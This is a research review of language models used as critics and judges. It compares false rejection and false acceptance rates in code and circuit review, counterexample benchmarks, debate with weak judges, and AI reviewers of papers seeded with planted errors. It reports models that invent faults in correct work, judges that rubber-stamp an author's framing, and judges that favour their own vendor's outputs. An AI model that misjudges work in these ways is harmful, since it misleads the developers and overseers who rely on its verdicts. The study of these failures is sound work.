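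In some of the false rejections, the models misapplied Verilog's rules. In others, they invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to legal syntax. Mahmud had three models review each module five times and took the majority verdict. This did not improve accuracy, because each model gave the same answer all five times for 93–94% of the modules.

Of the 114 faulty modules, 97 were failed attempts by code-writing models rather than inserted bugs. For 42 designs, Mahmud had both a real failure and an inserted bug, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models missed the real failure 28 of 504 times and the inserted bug only 9 of 504 times. Benchmarks that rely on inserted bugs, as much of Jin and Chen's does, therefore probably underestimate how often models accept faulty work in real use.

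### Errors in the labels

Better labels cut both false rejection rates in Farrag's results by nearly two-thirds between the audit and the adjudication, although the models' answers stayed the same.

The original labels had several problems. The MBPP files contained tests but never ran them, so all 533 programs labeled correct passed, and so did 252 labeled faulty. The 533 were copies of only 91 different programs, so a single bad label could count against a model several times. More than half of the MBPP programs labeled faulty did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told the models to ignore. At least 28 of these were correct apart from the indentation. If a model followed its instructions and accepted them, each one counted as a false acceptance.

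In one task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A critic that correctly rejects this program is scored as having made a false rejection.

Farrag eventually found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct. Some are minor. In 29 programs, the only defect appears at a numeric limit, for example when an integer becomes too large. If these programs count as correct, the two adjudicated rates become 5.0% and 8.7%. But many of the rejections were well founded. The last systematic check found 39 more defective programs, and in 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had named the defect.

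Wrong labels can also produce apparent false acceptances. Mahmud removed six pairs from the hardware benchmark because the module labeled faulty worked and had failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six pairs had accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent false acceptances. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same problem in HaluEval, a benchmark for deciding whether a source text supports an answer. Two judges disagreed with the label on the same 26 items, and a recheck found the judges right on 24 of them. In 23 of those 24, the text supported an answer that the benchmark had labeled unsupported.

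Anyone who measures a critic should recheck the items where it disagrees with the labels, but checking only those items overstates the critic's accuracy, because every correction turns an error into a success. Farrag mainly checked programs that at least one model had rejected, so defective programs that every model accepted may still be labeled correct. The actual false rejection rates may be slightly higher than 3.7% and 5.9% as a result.

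### What the explanations and fixes are worth

In one of Farrag's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a faulty program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model traced a call with 35 and 21 to a second call with 14 and 21, and showed that the program would then repeat the second call. A developer can check an objection like this in a minute. The model's corrected version passed the tests.

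Most of the reviews were similarly useful. When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, their corrected version passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the inserted defect. Jin and Chen had found that explanations matched the recorded type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. Their test was stricter in one respect, because the explanation had to fit a category such as "missing logic" or "value misuse", and a model can point to the right line without describing the bug in those terms.

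Farrag estimates that a team reviewing 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, would get 9.2 working fixes and two more false rejections. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if somebody reads the reviews, but a gate that uses only the verdict would add the false rejections with no benefit.

Explanations also show whether a critic found the fault or was right by luck. Mahmud had two models judge the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections against the real defects. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the 50 explanations that the models had marked as false, confirming 48. The human check was sensible because both judges favoured explanations from their own company's models, in one case by up to nine points. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did far worse, rejecting 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%.

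GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but their critiques cited a legal piece of syntax as the error and never mentioned the reset. An author who followed this advice would change the syntax and leave the fault in place. If the gate then ran the same critic again, the critic might well accept the module, because the syntax it had rejected would be gone.

Jin and Chen used the proposed fixes to catch false rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the corrected one on the same inputs. If both behave identically, or if only the corrected one fails, the filter overturns the rejection. The filter cut the average false rejection rate on MBPP from 69.0% to 28.9%. For Farrag's models, it overturned 62 of 195 false rejections.

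Running the two programs on the same input can also show that a rejection was right. In 64 of Farrag's cases, the supposedly correct program and the model's version gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allows. The requirement supported the model's version in 57 of these cases and the original in 2. The comparison therefore produced counterexamples that the model itself may never have stated.

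When models proposed fixes for programs that adjudication had confirmed as correct, 28.9% of the fixes broke the program or did not run. A system that applied every fix automatically would therefore damage some correct programs.

A critic that can run code does not necessarily test the code it is reviewing. Farrag gave 143 correct and 157 faulty programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with permission to run Python. Codex accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. Such a run can show that the rewrite works, but not whether the original had the alleged fault.

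### Reasons before the verdict

All of Jin and Chen's prompts, which Farrag reused, ask for the verdict before the explanation. GPT-4o does no reasoning before it answers, so the request for an explanation, rather than the explanation itself, must have made it reject more programs. Perhaps asking for a fix suggests that something is broken.

Mahmud tested the order directly on three models. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. The other prompts reversed the order, told the model to trace the circuit step by step, or did both. Each cell gives false acceptance and then false rejection:

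| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 1.8% / 58.8% | 2.6% / 53.5% | 3.5% / 38.6% |
| Verdict first, with tracing | 3.5% / 61.4% | 3.5% / 58.8% | 1.8% / 34.2% |
| Reason first | 10.5% / 33.3% | 13.2% / 23.7% | 2.6% / 27.2% |
| Reason first, with tracing | 8.8% / 19.3% | 14.0% / 18.4% | 3.5% / 15.8% |

Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about eight percentage points on average. The tracing instruction alone lowered it by one point, although it made the answers much longer. Using both raised it by 13 points. Tracing helps only if it comes early enough to affect the verdict. With the standard prompt, Gemma 4 once called a circuit correct, worked through its logic, and concluded in the same answer that it was faulty. Mahmud found 15 such contradictions, and putting the reason first resolved all of them correctly.

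Reasoning first also made the two GPT models miss more faults. GPT-4.1 accepted 10 of the 114 faulty modules instead of 2, and GPT-4.1 mini accepted 16 instead of 3. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes are faulty. At GPT-4.1's rates, reasoning first would prevent about 36 false rejections per 100 changes and add 0.7 false acceptances. That is worthwhile unless a false acceptance does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false rejection, which is possible when the check protects something important.

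The other nine models gained little, with accuracy changes between −1.3 and +4.8 points, none of them statistically significant. Several of these models already reason at length before they answer. Llama 3.3 70B's false rejection rate fell by 12 points, but its false acceptance rate rose by 10.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that, on fact-checking, reasoning before the verdict rather than after it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 89.5% to 88.0%. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had models judge open-ended answers, and asking for the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the reasoning. On hard comparisons, this often made weaker judges much less consistent, while a few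 of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly. Wahi reports that reasoning first helped in a working system.

Asking for reasons before the verdict is still a sensible default for a model that does not reason on its own. For other models the order may make no difference, and a developer should measure both error rates before relying on it.

### Why the findings differ

The age of the models cannot fully explain the difference between Jain's results and Mahmud's, because GPT-4.1 took part in both experiments and was lenient in Jain's but very strict in Mahmud's. In Jain's experiment, which used models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4.1 rejected at most 16.2% of the valid comments, since no judge rejected more, and accepted at least 46.5% of the invalid ones. In Mahmud's, with the standard prompt, it rejected 58.8% of the correct modules and accepted 1.8% of the faulty ones.

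Farrag's newer models rejected far fewer correct programs than Jin and Chen's did with the same programs, prompts and labels, so newer models are not generally stricter. Sampling settings and access routes also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Stronger models in the same family also did better. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

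Recent judges can be too lenient in other tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, usually because the judge mistook an unfinished task for a finished one. The ratio was still about two to one for the strongest judges, though GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were stricter than most. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. These figures depend on how much of the work was faulty as well as on how lenient the judge was, so they are harder to interpret than error rates.

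Bad labels explain part of Jin and Chen's result but probably not Jain's. The 14 judges unanimously accepted 26% of the comments that experts had labeled invalid. Even if the experts were wrong about all of those, a judge that accepted 75% of the comments labeled invalid would still have accepted about two-thirds of the rest.

The prompt can change a judge's error rates substantially. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared prompts for judges that look for errors in chains of reasoning. Telling the judge to check for missing premises raised detection of them by 11 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50%. Jain's prompt differed from the others in several ways. It asked for an analysis before the label. That order made three of Mahmud's 12 models accept more faulty modules, but only by 7 to 11 percentage points. Jain's prompt also presented the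 comments as a teaching assistant's, although it warned that they might be invalid. Its worked example showed a comment labelled "valid", and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that examples that lean towards approval can make a judge more lenient. Nobody has tested these differences separately on Jain's comments.

The main studies asked the model whether a program met its requirement or whether a comment was valid, and none told it to refute anything. A falsifying critic is given a less neutral instruction, so it may well reject sound work more often than the models in these studies did.

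A judge's performance also depends on what it can see. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents doing medical tasks. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, yet could not tell them from runs with errors that left the answer unchanged. With the full record, the judges reached 0.75 on a discrimination score where zero means no ability to tell faulty runs from correct ones. Changing the instructions made a difference of at most 0.10. Jain's judges had a corrected program to compare with, but it came from the model whose comments they were judging. If that model had misunderstood the bug, its correction could make a wrong comment look right.

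Judging comments on work differs from judging the work itself because a wrong comment comes with an argument in its favour, which can mislead the judge. In tests of models that handle images as well as text, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that telling judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers with plausible explanations by 25%. In the clinical study, showing judges the agent's own reasoning reduced their detection of misreported values.

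Models can reject wrong comments in easier conditions. As a control, Farrag rewrote 30 explanations to blame a line that was not at fault, and the judges caught all 30. But those judges saw a correct version of the program with the changed lines marked, so they could look up the answer. In tests of OSVerify, a Stanford system whose validator judges one alleged error at a time, judging single errors was also easier than judging a whole solution. But the tests measured how well a model ranks errors, and a judge can rank comments well and still approve too many of them.

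No study has given the same models both faulty work and faulty comments on that work, under the same prompt and with equally good labels, so the cause of the contradiction is still unknown.

The two results may be consistent. The comments in Jain's experiment were criticisms of a program, so a judge that approved a wrong comment accepted a fault that was absent or misdescribed. GPT-4o made much the same mistake when it reported a nonexistent fault in a correct program and rejected the program. Both results would follow if models were too inclined to judge that something is wrong. The critic in *Adversarial Review* that endorsed a reviewer's doubtful bug reports and added another would also fit this explanation. The lenient judges in *OSReward* would not, because they missed real failures.

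Researchers could separate the two tendencies with a fairly simple experiment that shows models two kinds of false comment on the same code, one reporting a fault where there is none and one calling a faulty line correct. A model that tends to agree would accept both, while a model that tends to believe in faults would accept only the first. The difference matters for a two-stage gate. If the critic invents an objection to a sound refund rule and the checker believes it just because it is an objection, the second stage doesn't protect against false rejection.

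## Tests that require a working counterexample

A second stage that runs code avoids this problem because it tests the objection directly. In several benchmarks, the critic must now produce an input that breaks the work. A program runs that input, and the critic scores only if the work fails. A bare verdict of "faulty" scores nothing, even when it is correct. When GPT-4.1 rejected a faulty circuit over a legal piece of syntax, the rejection counted as correct in Mahmud's accuracy figures, but it would score zero in these benchmarks.

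### A program that is almost right

Suppose a program must find the fewest coins that add up to an amount. Its input is the amount and a list of coin values, which always includes 1.

```
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        count += amount // coin
        amount = amount % coin
    return count
```

The program takes as many of the largest coin as will fit, then moves to the next largest. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, it is right for every amount. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it takes one 4 and two 1s and returns a count of 3. Two 3s also make 6, so the right answer is 2.

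A critic can flag this program as possibly wrong and still fail the test. It might submit coins of 1, 5 and 10 and an amount of 30, which the program handles correctly. Or it might submit coins of 3 and 4 and an amount of 5, for which the program wrongly returns 1. That input isn't a valid counterexample, because the task requires the list of coins to include a 1.

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) require a counterexample to meet three conditions. The input must obey the task's constraints, a known correct program must handle it, and the target program must fail on it. The first condition is easy to neglect. They found that only 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests, a widely used collection of programming problems, obeyed the constraints of their own problems.

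The code that enforces these conditions can also be wrong, so the system tests it first. A language model gives the input checker illegal inputs it should reject and unusual but legal ones it should accept, then fixes any mistakes. It tests the output checker in a similar way. People had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. Expert programmers later inspected 600 of the breaking inputs and found all of them valid.

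### Solving and refuting

The starting point for this kind of test is REFUTE, a benchmark that Sinha, Goel and colleagues built from recent programming competition problems (*Can Language Models Falsify?*, 2025). Each problem is paired with a wrong program for which human experts had already found a counterexample, meaning an input that makes the program fail. The model answers with a short program that generates such an input, so the input can be too long to write out.

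Even the best agents that could run code, such as OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, found working counterexamples for under 9% of the programs. Yet judging by its competition rating, o3-mini could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. The 48% is an estimate, not a measured score on these problems, but error in the estimate is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Checking a counterexample is easier than solving the problem, as many people expect. Anyone who has the coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6 can confirm the fault in seconds. But a critic first has to find the counterexample by searching a huge number of inputs, most of which the program handles correctly.

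Sinha and colleagues also showed the models a correct solution. Of six models, two gained a percentage point or less, o3-mini stayed at 9.3% with a plain prompt, and three did worse, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 8.0% to 3.4%. This may be because a correct solution can look nothing like the faulty one. A correct version of the coin program compares many combinations of coins, and reading it does not reveal that coins of 1, 3 and 4 make the faulty version fail.

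Running the correct solution is more useful than reading it. A loop that compared the two coin programs on every list made of 1 and two other coins up to 10, for every amount up to 20, would find the fault within 720 comparisons. In another REFUTE experiment, which searched random inputs, three models broke about 4% of the programs without the correct solution and between 7.7% and 15.1% with it. A developer who has a trusted older version of a program should therefore let the critic run that version.

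These scores are from early 2025, and later models do far better on similar tests. The later tests use different programs, so comparing the scores doesn't give an exact rate of progress. Shi and colleagues attacked programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed the official ones. Their system identifies where a program might be vulnerable, tries small inputs on it, then writes code to generate a larger attack. It broke 64.8% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.4% with GPT-5 Mini. A program counted as broken if it gave a wrong answer, crashed or timed out.

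DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 23.8% with its reasoning switched off. Removing the feedback loop that let the model correct a failed attack had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5 Mini's rate from 51.4% to 46.6%.

Shi and colleagues also added the successful attacks to an existing test collection, which raised the share of wrong programs it caught on ordinary problems from 85.7% to 96.3%. The share of correct programs that passed stayed at about 96%.

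### Verdicts without evidence

In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much unearned credit models get when they are graded only on whether they call a program faulty. They gave 12 models 173 faulty programs written by language models, each of which passed between 10% and 90% of its official tests. A model had to supply an input that made the program fail and the correct output for that input. In one condition they told the model that the program had a bug, and in the other the model had to decide whether it did.

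| Model | Solves the problem | Told of a bug: breaks the program | Not told: calls it faulty | Not told: calls it faulty and breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 68.8% | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 48.7% | 52.0% | 54.9% | 17.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 63.1% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 49.9% |

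When the models had to decide for themselves whether a program was faulty, about three in ten of their correct "faulty" verdicts came without a working test. For GPT-5 Nano, the share was two in three. Some of these models may have seen the fault but failed to write a test that exposed it, while others were probably guessing. All the programs were faulty, so a model that always answered "faulty" would have a perfect score in the fourth column and might have zero in the fifth.

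The models had the most trouble predicting where a program would go wrong, and they rarely failed because they broke the rules for inputs. When told about the bug, they wrote a legal input 86.4% of the time, but the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs on only 63.8% of the inputs. When a model found an input that separated the two programs, it nearly always gave the right output too.

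These averages no longer show a wide gap between solving and refuting. Six of the 12 models broke programs more often than they solved problems, and six did the reverse. The comparison slightly favors refuting, because Bansal and colleagues had selected problems that older models struggled to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems but was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 at breaking programs, so a developer cannot pick a critic by its coding score.

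Telling a model that a bug exists also helps it find bugs it would have missed. Among the faulty programs that a model had failed to flag when asked to decide for itself, it found working counterexamples for 33.6% on average once the prompt said there was a bug. This prompt would be risky with an ordinary judge, because it encourages the model to invent faults in correct work. But if a program checks each counterexample and discards any objection that doesn't run, an invented fault wastes only the time needed to run it, so a developer can push the model much harder to find faults.

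The gate should run the test before it sends the objection to the author. Models repaired 47.6% of faulty programs when told only that there was a bug, and 41.6% when they first wrote their own test. Bansal and colleagues found that tests that missed the fault made the repairs worse.

All 12 models are older than the strongest ones at the end of 2026, which probably score higher.

### Counterexamples in real software

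*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for counterexamples in larger software, where programs are longer and tasks less precise than in programming competitions. It used 4,487 patches that AI agents had written for five coding benchmarks and that had passed all the official tests. For each patch, an agent running GPT-5.5 listed what the task required, looked for a requirement the patch might violate, and wrote a test for it. The test had to pass on the benchmark's reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent then compared the test with the task description and discarded it if the task didn't require the behavior it checked.

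The system refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of the patches. Nobody knows how many of the patches were faulty, so this is not a success rate like those above. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which supplied only 28 of the patches. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written specifically to avoid such gaps.

In one case, the patch had to move readers' notes from one book record to another in the Open Library catalogue and report how many notes it could not move because of a conflict. The patch reported 1 whenever there was any conflict. It passed the official test, which contained only one conflict, but failed a test with two.

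A test can also meet every mechanical condition without showing that a patch is wrong. One DeepSWE task concerned a text display that follows the newest entries unless the user scrolls away. The task required a flag that shows whether the display is "following the end", but did not define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution set the flag to false in that case, while all 30 patches set it to true because the display was at the end. The new test passed on the reference and failed on all 30 patches, but the patches differed from the reference only in how they resolved an unclear sentence.

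In such cases, Yao and colleagues treat the task as unclear and don't count the test against the patch if the task never states the requirement and more than half of the models ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks were unclear. The rule is reasonable but crude because, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, most models could make the same mistake.

Another version of the system audited only a few patches per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks it refuted 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, but only 49.2% of its refutations matched the full audit's results. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear tasks. A gate that finds a working counterexample to an unstated requirement should therefore check with the requirement's owner before treating the change as faulty.

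### Counterexamples to theorems

In mathematics, the statement determines what counts as a counterexample, so no reference solution is needed. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the strictest evidence of all these tests. One model proposes a counterexample, and a second model must prove that it works. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

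Such tasks are scarce, so Li and colleagues made about 575,000 of them by deleting conditions from true theorems. Take the theorem "if n is prime and n is greater than 2, then n is odd". Without the condition "greater than 2" it becomes "every prime is odd", which is false because 2 is prime and even. (Some of the new statements may still be true, because the deleted condition was unnecessary.)

The deleted condition also gives the model a hint, because any counterexample must violate it. Otherwise the counterexample would also refute the original theorem. During training, the models received a reward of 0.8 for proving that a counterexample worked and 0.2 for proving that something violated the deleted condition, so they could learn from problems they had only partly solved. This raised first-attempt success on held-out problems from about 43% to 49%.

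On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained models solved 222 on the first attempt, and the best existing prover solved 127. With nine attempts, the trained models solved 302 and the prover solved 224. These numbers understate how often models find counterexamples, because a correct counterexample doesn't count if the model can't prove it in Lean. The highest possible score is unknown because the program that translated the problems into Lean made some mistakes.

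*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding test. The model writes its counterexample as one line of Python, and a program written for that theorem checks that each remaining condition holds and the conclusion fails. Six commercial models from Google and DeepSeek found valid counterexamples to between 42% and 58% of 201 false statements. A language model had written the checking programs, so one of the researchers reviewed 177 of their results by hand and agreed with 97.7% of them.

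Training a falsifying critic only on false statements may teach it to reject true ones. In one set of experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to imitate 1,000 worked counterexamples, all to false statements. It then recognised none of 347 true theorems when the prompt resembled its training, and called 70% of them false when asked directly whether each was true or false. Before this training, the model had recognised only 27% with the first prompt, but most of its failures came from running out of space before giving a verdict.

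Further training with rewards from the checking program repaired the damage, but the form of the reward mattered. One version gave partial credit for a counterexample that met some of the conditions. A failed attempt in the right format earned at least 0.10, while answering that there was no counterexample lost the model 0.20. The other version rewarded only successful counterexamples and gave zero for failed attempts and for answering that there was none. Both versions produced about equally good counterexamples, but the model recognised 33% of the true theorems after training with partial credit and 66% after training without it. A critic therefore needs to be able to give up without penalty, both in training and in its instructions.

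### Claims that no program can check

Most of these tests depend on an existing correct answer. TestJack discards any test that the reference solution fails, so it can't find a fault that the reference shares. A newly proposed change usually has no reference solution. Its developer can still write some desired properties as code, as Zouak and colleagues do for theorems, but not all of them. Their tools, for example, cover undergraduate algebra and analysis but not topology.

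The refund rule is a borderline case. Fixed code could send a list of requests to a test copy of the support agent and add up the refunds to determine whether the total reached $50. But somebody would still have to read the exchange to judge whether the agent had obeyed its instructions at each step, because that depends on what the instructions mean.

No program input can disprove the claim that the shop's policy is fair to customers, that an experiment supports a paper's conclusion, or that a research plan is worth its cost. A critic can still raise specific objections to claims like these, but a person or another model has to judge whether the objections are right.

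## Tests on reasoning, papers and research proposals

When a program can't check the work, researchers need another source of reference labels. They can ask experts to mark errors, or they can plant errors in sound work. A research proposal may contain no errors and still be a waste of money, so tests on proposals have relied on experts' preferences.

### Right answers and bad reasoning

Cancelling the two 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. A judge that only compares the final answer with an answer key will pass the first calculation, but a judge that checks the reasoning should reject both.

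The same thing can happen with a proposed change. Suppose the shop keeps total unapproved refunds below $50 per order, and the author argues that this is safe because customers rarely claim twice. The new rule is safe, but only because the limit applies to the whole order. The author's argument would support the faulty rule just as well, so it isn't a reliable basis for the next change.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes trial runs on mathematics in which a critic reviewed another model's solutions and missed faults in them. In one case, the solver had to find the largest value of a ratio over a family of sequences. It asserted that a sequence falling in equal steps gives the maximum, and its final number was right. The critic listed this assertion as a claim to check, but repeated much the same argument for it and moved on to the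 arithmetic. In another case, the solver's answer to a puzzle about handing out candy was 300, which differed from the official answer, but the critic called the derivation "logically sound".

Scored against an answer key, the critic would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, although it made the same mistake in both. One remedy is to have experts mark the faulty steps, as in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of long solutions with annotated errors. The choice of standard affects the score. In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 did much worse when its reasons also had to match the experts'.

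### Accepting the author's framing

For their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with dependable answer keys, which they hid from the models. They used 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unknown rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A proposer attempted the task. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, the judge, then decided whether it was correct. The critic and the judge could read the programs but not run them.

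The paper gives the critics' errors as shares of all solutions. Dividing by the shares of wrong and correct solutions gives these approximate rates:

| Critic | Task | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | programs | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | programs | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 37% | 16% |

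All five critics were too lenient, unlike most of the code reviewers in the experiments by Mahmud and by Jin and Chen. The prompt may be partly responsible, because for the programming problems it described a collaborative review and told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the transcripts and classify how the critics and judges had reached their verdicts. Critics that reached the right verdict had nearly always worked something out for themselves. When critics wrongly endorsed a solution, 85–100% of the transcripts, depending on the model and task, showed what the paper calls frame inheritance, in which the critic adopts the author's rule or way of breaking up the problem and checks the solution against that instead of the problem.

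In a puzzle, the author guesses a rule from the examples and uses it to fill in the new grid. A critic that only checks whether the grid follows from the rule will find that it does, even if the rule is wrong. To find that error, the critic has to check the rule against the examples. A critic of the refund rule would make the same mistake if it accepted the author's description of the rule as "a $50 limit" and tested claims of $30, $49 and $70. The review would look thorough, and the agent would handle all three claims correctly.

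This kind of rubber-stamping is hard to spot because the critic has done real work. A judge did the same thing on one of the puzzles, in a run without a critic. The author had described the answer as four quarters: the original grid, two mirror images and the original again. The judge compared rows of the answer with that description and marked them as matching. The answer had 165 wrong cells, and one of the puzzle's examples contradicted the description.

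On programs, judges more often took shortcuts, such as repeating the author's claims as though they had confirmed them. In 35–70% of their false acceptances, they ran through only the test cases that the author or critic had already supplied. The false rejections had a different cause. Judges usually argued themselves into the wrong verdict at some length, and critics of code often traced the program incorrectly. One critic left out a line that updates a counter, concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the faulty trace when the author pointed out the missing line. (The critic in *Adversarial Review* had the opposite weakness and dropped a real bug when the reviewer argued back.)

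The exact percentages may be unreliable, because no person checked Claude's classifications. Claude also used a different questionnaire for each type of right or wrong verdict, so it knew which verdicts were errors when it looked for an explanation. The individual transcripts are more convincing. They also support Qiu and Gill's instruction that a reviewer should work out what a correct solution would do before reading the proposed one, because a critic that has its own rule for the puzzle can compare it with the author's.

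### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a critic would help a weaker judge. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge reads a solution and its author's defence but hears from no critic. They scored the judges on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B helped a smaller Qwen judge reject a program that builds a tree with n nodes and a required total s, where the total is the sum of the sizes of all the tree's branches. The program refused totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. On its own, the judge had checked the sample inputs and one trivial case and found nothing wrong. After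 the critic mentioned the correct bound, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, and saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% in debate. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program fails when its input is 0. The judge replied with a table showing a special case for 0 that the code does not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

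A critic can make a judge more accurate overall while also making it more likely to accept faulty work. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the puzzle answers without hearing any argument, it wrongly accepted 16.0% of all answers and wrongly rejected 21.0%. When it also read the critic's opinion, it wrongly accepted 19.2% and wrongly rejected only 0.8%. This nearly halved its total errors, but would be a bad trade for a gate where a false acceptance does much more harm than a false rejection. Debate did reduce this judge's false acceptances compared with consultancy, from 27.7% to 18.5% of all answers, because the author's defence was so persuasive on its own.

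Elasky and colleagues also varied the set-up:

- Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time, so one critique is enough.
- A stronger judge needed the critic less. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.
- Sceptical instructions could backfire. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the author's defence and trace the code itself. The smaller Qwen judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs, and in one case it overruled an author and a critic who were both right. Removing these instructions, along with one to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, raised its consultancy score by about eight points. The gpt-oss judge did worse without them.

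Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as the paper acknowledges. But a developer can easily test both conditions on a small labelled sample before adding a critic. They can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge working alone, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic reports.

### Errors planted in research papers

Research papers are longer than these tasks, and much of the evidence for their claims is in other documents. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewing systems on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the models' training data.

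Each paper had three faulty copies and one clean copy. Each faulty copy contained one error in a citation, one in the mathematics, one in the numbers and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. A language model planted the errors in the paper's source text, and a program checked each edit before accepting it. The errors came in three grades, from subtle to blatant. A subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value from another paper, while a blatant one reverses that paper's conclusion. Mathematical errors range from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

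Three judge models from different companies then decided whether each review had identified each error. The table gives the percentage of errors found in the astrophysics papers and then in the machine-learning papers. It covers the systems that used a long set of reviewing instructions and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
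|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |

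Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In this test it used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies and always checks calculations with code and citations against the cited papers. Two small open models that other groups had trained on human reviews found less than 3% of the errors.

The differences between models were much larger when the prompt was only a one-sentence request for a referee report. On astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The models may have detected some of the other errors but left them out of their reports, as a human referee might leave out a typo or a slightly wrong decimal.

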